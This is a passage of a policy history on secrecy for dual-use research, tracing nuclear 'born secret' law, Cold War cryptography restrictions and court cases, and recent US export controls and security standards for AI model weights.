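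The report may have helped other countries to build a bomb. An official account is more useful to a rival than a good guess because it confirms which guesses are right, so the rival doesn't have to test the others. The second group of tests ignored this effect. The report's defenders could argue that the rules were supposed to admit only what a rival could soon find out, and that Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union's later progress doesn't show how much the report contributed, because the Soviet Union had started its project three years before the report and had spies in the American and Canadian programs.

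The scientists who advised Groves on further releases thought that secrecy would eventually do more harm than good. In November 1945 a committee under Tolman that included Robert Oppenheimer saw good reasons for close control of information if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

### A law that classifies by subject

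In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to write the division between science and engineering into law. Scientists would be free to share "basic scientific information", which included any result that someone could achieve. The government could restrict "related technical information", meaning the processes for achieving those results. One witness told the Senate that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. Senators dropped the distinction and put almost the whole subject under control.

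The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to produce power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium
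- the use of that material in producing energy

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The 1954 version of the definition added the word "design".

Information on these subjects is called "born secret" or "born classified" because it belongs to the category from the moment someone produces it. The table compares it with information classified under the executive order.

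| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order, which a president can rewrite | An act of Congress |
| What makes it secret | An authorized official's decision | Its subject |
| Whose information it can be | The government's, or information the government controls | Anyone's, as the government reads the law |
| Proof of harm | The official must be able to describe the expected damage | None at first; officials consider the risk when they decide whether to declassify |
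| When secrecy ends | On a set date or event, ordinarily within 25 years | When the government declassifies it |

Officials still have to judge whether a new piece of information fits the Atomic Energy Act's definition, but they start from the assumption that it is secret. If no official acts, the information stays secret, whereas under ordinary classification it would stay open.

Open research recovered slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army, released no substantial amount of information for more than a year. It opened large areas of physics and biology in August 1948 but still effectively prohibited unclassified work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

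The law does not explicitly say that it applies to private work. In 1947 the Attorney General told the commission that Congress had apparently meant to include it, but suggested amending the Act to remove any doubt, which Congress did not do. The question hardly arose until 1960, because nearly all nuclear research took place under government contracts or access agreements. Then several companies asked to develop gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs by spinning it. In 1964 the commission's staff wrote that the definition covered information from any person, even one who had never taken part in government atomic work. Later that decade the commission asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four complied.

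An article in the *George Washington Law Review*, reprinted in the House committee's report, disputes the government's reading. It points out that Congress almost always described Restricted Data as coming from the government's own program. The 1954 Act also lets the commission restrict information only when a law grants it that power. The article concludes that the Act may not cover private discoveries at all. At most, it argues, the government could punish a private researcher for disclosing information with intent to harm the United States or with reason to believe that the disclosure would do so, but it could not require the researcher to get a security clearance.

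The government allows one exception to secrecy from birth. Researchers may openly study new methods of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. The exception does not cover the established methods, gaseous diffusion and gas centrifuges. It lets a field develop before secrecy begins, but researchers may have to stop publishing just when their work starts to succeed.

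### SILEX, a private invention

In 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a new way to enrich uranium. The process, called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), uses laser pulses to excite only molecules that contain uranium-235, the form needed for reactors and bombs. In 1996 an American enrichment company, USEC, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. A cheaper method of enriching uranium for power stations could also help a country make weapons, so the US government wanted to protect the details.

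By then the Department of Energy had limited its own power over private information. Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. These steps resemble an ordinary classification decision, although the information is supposed to be secret already. The department made the rule in response to public interest groups that had criticized classifying private work at all, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

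The Department of Energy first used the procedure in June 2001. Its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) names the company and the process but not the secret elements. The general principle remained public, and FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* refers readers to a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper with unclassified details. Classification did not stop the US nuclear regulator from later licensing a commercial enrichment plant in North Carolina that would use the process, as FAS reported, despite objections that the technology could help weapons to spread.

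FAS at first called SILEX the only known case of its kind, but Secrecy News later corrected this. A former head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled that the government had treated some private work on laser fusion as classified in the early 1970s. His successor remembered another case involving a different laser method for enriching uranium.

SILEX is weak evidence that the government can force secrecy on an unwilling inventor. An official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision, so no court had to consider whether the Act covers private inventions.

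### The hydrogen bomb article

The government faced an unwilling publisher in 1979, but before then it had usually relied on cooperation. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to make a similar concession. It planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. The article explained the Teller–Ulam design, the arrangement that makes a hydrogen bomb work. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, Morland had pieced the design together entirely from unclassified sources. The editors argued that nuclear secrecy had kept the public from properly discussing safety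 and accidents.

The government sued, and on March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The government argued that the article combined ideas nobody had published together, and that the combination described the weapon more accurately than anything in print. It did not claim that Morland had stolen secrets or seen classified documents, but it argued that his own ideas could be Restricted Data, because such information is "classified at birth".

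The first argument resembles the rule on compilation, but that rule applies only to information that the government owns or controls. Here the government used the same reasoning against a writer who had done his own research.

The magazine replied that anyone diligent could find the same material and that other countries either had it or could get it. It cited a 1945 ruling that threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues and other lawful sources. It also said the Act was too broad and too vague, since a citizen could not know what the government had declassified, and pointed out that the Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing.

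Warren rejected these arguments. The article contained ideas that he could not find in public sources and that he considered vital to the bomb's operation. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, the author had needed skill to recognize which ones mattered. He also held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad and that "communicating" includes publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government argued that this case was different because Morland's article was technical rather than historical and because a specific law authorized the injunction.

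The magazine appealed. Before the appeal was decided, the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, published essentially the same information on September 16, 1979, in a piece by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. The injunction against *The Progressive* could no longer keep the information secret, so the government dropped the case as moot and the court lifted the injunction.

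The parties reached a final settlement a year later. The court released about 95 percent of the secret filings, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. But Warren refused to remove his original orders from the record, and the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

No higher court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to make private ideas secret from birth, or whether Congress meant the law to cover them. Warren, a trial judge, issued only a preliminary decision and never directly addressed the "born secret" principle. Quist calls the case the only lawsuit the government has brought over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. Mark and Scher nevertheless suggest the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

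## Cryptography research from the 1970s to the 1990s

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on encryption and kept it secret. Then banks began to need encryption, and academics began to publish on it. A cipher, a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the key can read it, is more like an AI architecture than a bomb is, because its design fits on a few pages and building it takes no rare material such as uranium. No law made ciphers secret as soon as they were invented, so the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart relied on owning the research, on companies' cooperation, and on laws written for patents and arms exports.

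### A public cipher with secret reasons

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's answer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for its design secret. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped to design the cipher, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He warns readers that he has strong opinions about it.

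DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits (zeros and ones), using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of the same operation. In each round, it mixes half of the block with part of the key, then looks up the result in eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. Without them, an attacker could find the key with simple algebra. The tables' contents looked arbitrary, and the public could not tell how the designers had chosen them.

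The designers had chosen the tables to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. The machine mixes the same key into both, and this doesn't change how they differ, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key.

The tables then reveal information because some output differences are more common than others. For any input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference from two pairs. In one DES table, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference in eight of the 32 pairs, and half of the possible output differences never occur. An attacker can follow the most likely differences from round to round to predict how the two encrypted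 messages will differ, and a pair that matches the prediction provides evidence about the key.

IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974. One of the team's design rules was that no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference could produce the same output difference. Other rules made differences spread to many tables, so an attack on the full cipher would succeed only if many unlikely events all occurred.

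After discussions with the NSA, IBM did as the agency asked and published none of this, although it had begun the work for a commercial customer. Explaining the tables would have disclosed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman, an IBM developer, as saying that his team numbered its papers and locked them in safes because they "were considered U.S. government classified".

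The secret lasted about 16 years. In 1989 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without saying how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a Japanese cipher called FEAL, and Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed with several papers. An attack on the full DES was impractical because, by their estimate, it would need about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

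Many people suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that only the NSA could use. Coppersmith said the designers were hiding a strength. Biham and Shamir's estimate supports him, and they were outsiders, so the claim does not rest on his word alone. But because of the secrecy, FEAL's designers could not have read about differential cryptanalysis, which was later used to break their cipher.

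The length of its key, which was public, eventually made DES insecure. Critics had said from the start that 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying one after another.

### Public-key encryption, discovered twice

DES, like every earlier cipher, requires two people to share a secret key before they can communicate. In 1970 James Ellis, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, realized that this might not be necessary. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces the idea to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what had been added and could subtract it.

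Ellis wanted a mathematical version of this trick and called it "non-secret encryption". It is now called public-key encryption. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it.

Ellis had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ after abandoning a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem from his mentor. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalled that it was described to him as a "really cool problem". His solution relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

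Academics soon rediscovered all of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it released a history by Ellis, who had died shortly before. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reports that two of his original papers remained classified until March 2016, when GCHQ published them.

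NSA director Admiral Bobby Inman claimed in a speech that his agency had also discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and classified them. Nobody had verified this when GCHQ made its announcement, according to the article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. Diffie first learned from Inman's remarks that he might have had predecessors. He later accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the same discovery independently.

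Ellis defends the secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He writes that most scientists want to publish first because their work becomes valuable as it spreads, while cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. This is a good argument for hiding an attack such as differential cryptanalysis, but a much weaker one for hiding public-key encryption, which is most useful when strangers all use the same method.

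GCHQ's lead was also short. It had the idea of public-key cryptography six years before the academics, Cocks's method four years before them, and Williamson's method two years before them. For the next two decades, the agency was protecting little more than the fact that it had been first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* acknowledges that the open version became the basis of most internet security.

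### A secret algorithm inside a commercial chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and other equipment. It would give customers strong encryption, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The NSA designed the chip's algorithm, Skipjack, and classified it Secret. Manufacturers could buy the chip and put it into products such as an AT&T telephone device, but its tamper-resistant hardware made it difficult to open the chip and read the design.

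Customers had to trust the Skipjack cipher without being able to examine it. To reassure them, the government let five well-known cryptographers study it in 1993. They mainly reviewed the NSA's design and evaluation process, and reported that the head of the NSA's evaluation team was confident there was no better way to break Skipjack than to try every key.

The first serious problem was in the system for giving investigators access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat that system while still using the encryption, as Crypto Museum recounts. He didn't need to know the secret algorithm to find this.

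The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher on June 24, 1998. The next day, after several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted their first findings in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. In a fuller analysis, *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), they removed just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, each of which combines two strings of bits. They could then break the cipher with about 500 chosen messages and a few seconds on a personal computer. They concluded that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety.

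In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) described an attack that worked against 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds. They reversed the logic of differential cryptanalysis by looking for differences that can never occur. If a trial key produces one, that key must be wrong, and the attacker eliminates keys until only the right one is left. The attack was only about four times faster than trying all the keys, so it would have been useless in practice, and it did not extend to the full cipher.

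The NSA's claim survived by a narrow margin. A narrow margin is not necessarily a flaw, because a designer with secret knowledge of every likely attack can safely leave out unnecessary work. But outsiders could not tell whether the design was precise or fragile while the algorithm was secret, and five reviewers with limited time were no substitute for the many researchers who began studying it the day it was released.

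### The seeds that nobody could explain

The longest-running suspicion concerned a few numbers in the elliptic curves that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted as a public standard in 2000. Elliptic curves are equations that computers use to make digital signatures and agree on keys. The most common family has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Security depends on the choice of b, because some curves are easier to attack than others.

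To show that nobody had picked b to make the curve weak, the standard derives it from another number, the seed. A computer runs the seed through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable output, and calculates b from the result. Anyone can repeat the calculation. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and a hash does not prevent someone from trying many seeds. If the NSA had known of an attack that worked on one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that produced a weak curve.

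Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recall a similar accusation from the early 1990s, when supporters of RSA said the NSA had put a back door in an earlier signature standard. The suspicion grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption, and it had some basis. In 2014 NIST withdrew its approval of the random number generator Dual EC because whoever chose its constants, which the NSA had supplied, could have built in a back door.

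Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, provided the curve seeds in 1997. He said he had made them by hashing a joke phrase, but he could not prove it, and he died in 2023. Weis requested the records from NIST, which replied in 2019 that it had none (*Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The explanation may therefore have been lost rather than kept secret. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding the phrase, which rose to $36,864 if the winner gave the money to charity.

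On October 16, 2026, Anthropic published the answer. An employee had asked an internal Claude model to find out how the seeds had originated, without mentioning the joke phrase. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model did it in under half an hour:

1. It guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and tested 34 possibilities against the published seeds.
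2. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. The probability of this happening by chance was one in 5,810.
3. It reconstructed the generator's internal state from the bits that remained, using a mathematical technique called lattice reduction for the harder cases.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

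The ten recovered starting times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, someone started the program on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was its 1,842nd candidate. The method reproduces all 160 bits of each seed, as news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports, so the match can't be a coincidence. Valsorda confirmed the result.

A back door is now much less likely, because a clock and a standard generator leave little room for choosing the output, although someone could still have run the program at many different times and kept a convenient result. According to news.at, the NSA published the first candidate in each run that gave a valid curve, but the Russian news report *Claude разгадал 25-летнюю загадку АНБ и обнаружил источник секретных чисел* (2026) states that the program skipped some suitable candidates for unknown reasons. The model also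 could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163.

The NSA could probably have prevented most of this in 2000 with one sentence about the generator and the starting times. Unlike an explanation of the DES tables, that sentence would not have revealed a method of attack.

### Secrecy orders on private inventors

After Diffie and Hellman's paper, the NSA had to deal with cryptography researchers outside the agency. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing in a private capacity, warned a professional society of engineers that its members might violate arms export rules if they discussed encryption at an international conference, but the conference went ahead. The following spring the government turned to patent law to restrict cryptography research.

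Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows the defense agencies any patent application that might affect national security. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

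Inventors may appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, though lost sales are hard to prove for a product that never went on the market. A little over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, many of them covering inventions that the government had paid for.

In April 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two encryption devices. One order went to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had designed a device for encrypting computer data with support from the National Science Foundation. Under the order, he could have gone to prison for explaining his research to a student. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had used their own money to invent the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios.

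Both men went to the press, and the chancellor of Davida's university protested. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman later called the Davida order a mistake but defended the Nicolai order, saying that his staff had disagreed about the scrambler and that he had chosen the cautious course.

The Patent Office repeated the mistake in January 1987. At the army's request, it issued a secrecy order to Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute for a method of proving one's identity without revealing any secret information. They had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days of their complaint.

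In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that officials would violate the First Amendment if they used the arms export rules to require a license for publishing privately developed ideas about cryptography. The government left the rules unchanged, which the House Committee on Government Operations criticized in its 1980 report.

### Voluntary review

In January 1979 Inman argued his case in public, which was unusual for a director of the NSA. He warned that open research on cryptography could damage national security by helping foreign governments protect their messages from the NSA and by exposing weaknesses in American codes. The agency wanted a law that would let it review papers before publication.

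The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought academics and NSA officials together in 1980 to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change a paper or not publish it. An advisory committee would consider disputes, and authors could still refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would restrain research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

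The physicists of 1940 had accepted a similar system, but they ran it themselves, feared a German bomb, and promised authors credit for withheld papers. The NSA's system lacked these advantages. Some cryptographers sent in their work and others ignored the system, which gradually lost importance.

A case in 1989 exposed the main weakness of voluntary restraint, which was that anyone else with a copy of a paper could still publish it. The NSA objected to publication of a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. Xerox agreed not to publish it, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it on the internet.

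### The rule for fundamental research

Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, extended his warning to other sciences in January 1982. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in fields such as computing and lasers should accept voluntary review. If they didn't, he said, they would face a public backlash and much harsher laws once people learned how much technology the Soviet Union was acquiring from the United States.

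The National Academy of Sciences responded by appointing a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared in September 1982. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of the damage came from universities or open scientific publication. It thought the United States could protect itself better by staying ahead through good research, which depends on scientists being able to read and criticize each other's work.

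The panel proposed that the government leave most university research free and classify the small part that needed secrecy. Between the two it left a narrow gray area for research that met all of these conditions:

- The technology is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
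- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or other countries that have it protect it equally well.

The panel suggested limited contract terms for such work, under which a sponsor could comment on a paper before publication but could not veto it. A good deal of AI research today might meet the other tests for the gray area, with another rival in place of the Soviet Union, because a new training method can go from an idea to a product within months. The last condition would exclude much of this research, since researchers in several countries work on the same methods.

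President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, adopted most of the panel's approach but not the gray area. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, unlike proprietary research, industrial development and production. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. If the research is unclassified, agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute allows them to.

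That exception matters because export controls are based on statutes. The export rules contain a matching exemption for research that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. A university that accepts a contract limiting publication would lose the exemption and might need licenses for its foreign students, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

No later president appears to have revoked the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department told its offices to follow it in 2010. But like the executive order on classification, it is only a presidential policy. Agencies have also attached restrictions to sensitive but unclassified research, a category close to the middle one that the directive rejected.

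The directive does not specifically mention AI, and it affects the field mainly through the export exemption. The exemption covers an architecture that a university team designs and publishes, so the team's foreign members can work on it without a license. It does not cover the same architecture if a company develops it and keeps it as a trade secret, because proprietary work falls outside the definition. In 1985 this distinction roughly matched the one between universities and industry. Much of today's most advanced AI research takes place in companies that publish some results and withhold others, so whether the exemption applies depends largely on what each company decides to publish.

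### Bernstein v. Department of State

The directive protected research as policy, but Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the courts to protect it as a constitutional right. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function into a cipher. The government restricted the export of ciphers but not of hash functions, and Snuffle showed that this distinction meant little. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper on the method and the program's source code, the version that people write and read. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need an arms export license.

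Bernstein sued in February 1995. The department then conceded that he could publish the paper but not the code. The courts still had to decide whether a program is speech when it describes a method that its author may freely explain in English.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December 1996, she held that licensing encryption software under the arms export rules was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had meanwhile begun moving control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she held that the Commerce Department's new rules were unconstitutional for the same reason.

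A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, that they had no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow, covering source code that cryptographers use to express scientific ideas, and said that much other software is not expressive.

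The appeals court expressed no opinion on whether object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, is speech, although Mark and Scher write that the court denied it was. Model weights are closer to object code than to anything a person would read, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether the First Amendment protects them.

In September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the ruling is not a precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules and let people publish encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel, and Bernstein challenged the new rules. She dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules against his research.

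Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that national security interests could outweigh this protection, and it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. The decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

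## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

In the encryption cases, the US government applied export rules to source code. For AI, it first restricted sales of advanced chips to China, starting in October 2022, and later turned to model weights. In June 2026, it restricted foreigners' access to two models without singling out any part of them as needing protection.

### Critical technical artifacts

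In October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), which told the national security agencies how to use and protect AI. It defines "critical technical artifacts" as information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. This information usually concerns one model or a group of related models.

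This test resembles the Pentagon manual's question about how much time a disclosure would save a rival. Applied to the AI technology of 2024, it covered the weights of any trained system and, in some cases, the training data and code. The memorandum added that future paradigms may rely on different artifacts. For example, if researchers learned to train a powerful model on a few ordinary computers, stolen weights would save a rival very little, and the training method would become the valuable part.

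A general training method fits the definition poorly because it helps with many unrelated models. The memorandum covered such methods separately. It directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to critical technical artifacts or to private knowledge about training techniques, algorithmic improvements and hardware. The memorandum did not classify any of this information. A new memorandum replaced it in June 2026.

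### The export rule on weights

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department put model weights under export control for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry called 4E091 to the list of controlled technologies. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, gave several reasons for choosing the weights and not the architecture:

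- Architectures and code are often public, and reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights.
- A model without trained weights produces meaningless output.
- A rival who wants to train its own weights needs thousands of advanced chips for several months, and the United States already restricts those chips.
- Anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make weapons.
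- A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, so a single theft could have permanent effects.

The case for controlling weights therefore depends on the controls on chips. A rival with enough chips could train its own model, so withholding the weights would only delay it and raise its expenses. The bureau also acknowledged that companies with unpublished models had made private algorithmic advances that produced better results from the same amount of computing. Entry 4E091 did not cover those advances, even though the bureau's argument that architectures are usually public does not apply to them.

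Under the rule, a company needed a license to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The bureau would normally refuse the license unless the weights were going to one of 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could receive weights without a license if they met certain security conditions. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

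Several things remained free of the new license requirement:

- weights that a developer had published
- models that a developer made by giving published weights a relatively small amount of extra training
- unpublished models less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them
- remote use of any model through an app or a programming interface
- access to weights by an American developer's foreign employees

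The bureau exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Published weights let small companies build products and independent researchers study safety. The bureau also knew of no published model that had reached the threshold.

The rule had no practical effect on weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but two days earlier the bureau began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies.

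### Computation as a measure of ability

The bureau used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for a model's abilities, citing evidence that more computation produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. That evidence does not show that two models with different architectures are equally capable if they took the same amount of computation to train.

The private algorithmic advances that the bureau acknowledged make the problem worse, because better methods reduce the computation a given ability requires. Suppose a model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in early 2025, putting it above the threshold. If better methods cut the computation to a fifth, an equally capable model would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations and need no license.

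The rule provided for raising the threshold but not for lowering it. As published models improved, the exemption for weaker models would have covered more unpublished ones, while more efficient training would have kept others below the fixed figure. The bureau said, however, that it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

The rule also let companies decide for themselves whether a model was weak enough to be exempt, or ask the bureau.

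### How well companies protect their weights

Export rules do little to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements. The research organization RAND (2024) studied how attackers might steal weights and how companies could stop them. It identified 38 methods of attack, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building, and sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs with little money to the best-equipped states.

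RAND researchers estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of succeeding by finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five groups of attackers. Level one consists of basic measures that stop only amateurs. Level five uses measures such as isolated networks to resist the most capable states, and some of what it requires was not yet feasible in 2024. The levels are benchmarks that companies have no legal duty to meet.

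The study also recommended steps that companies could take within a year, though few had done so:

- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems
- let fewer people have access to them
- make it harder to send weights out through the systems that use them
- watch for employees who might steal them
- run the model on hardware that protects the weights even while it is using them

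According to Daily Sabah, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. That is enough to withstand conventional cyberattacks but not spying by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

The rating comes from two unnamed people, but other evidence supports it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level three. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its defenses were not good enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Both statements appear in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The Israeli news site ynet notes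 in *חשש בארה"ב* that the newspaper's report offers no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

Better protection would slow the companies down. Rosen says they would have to cut some systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers.

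### The order of June 12, 2026

The 2025 rule would have let people use any model remotely, but seventeen months later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards to block cybersecurity tasks, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, it required a license before Anthropic could export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or provide either to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

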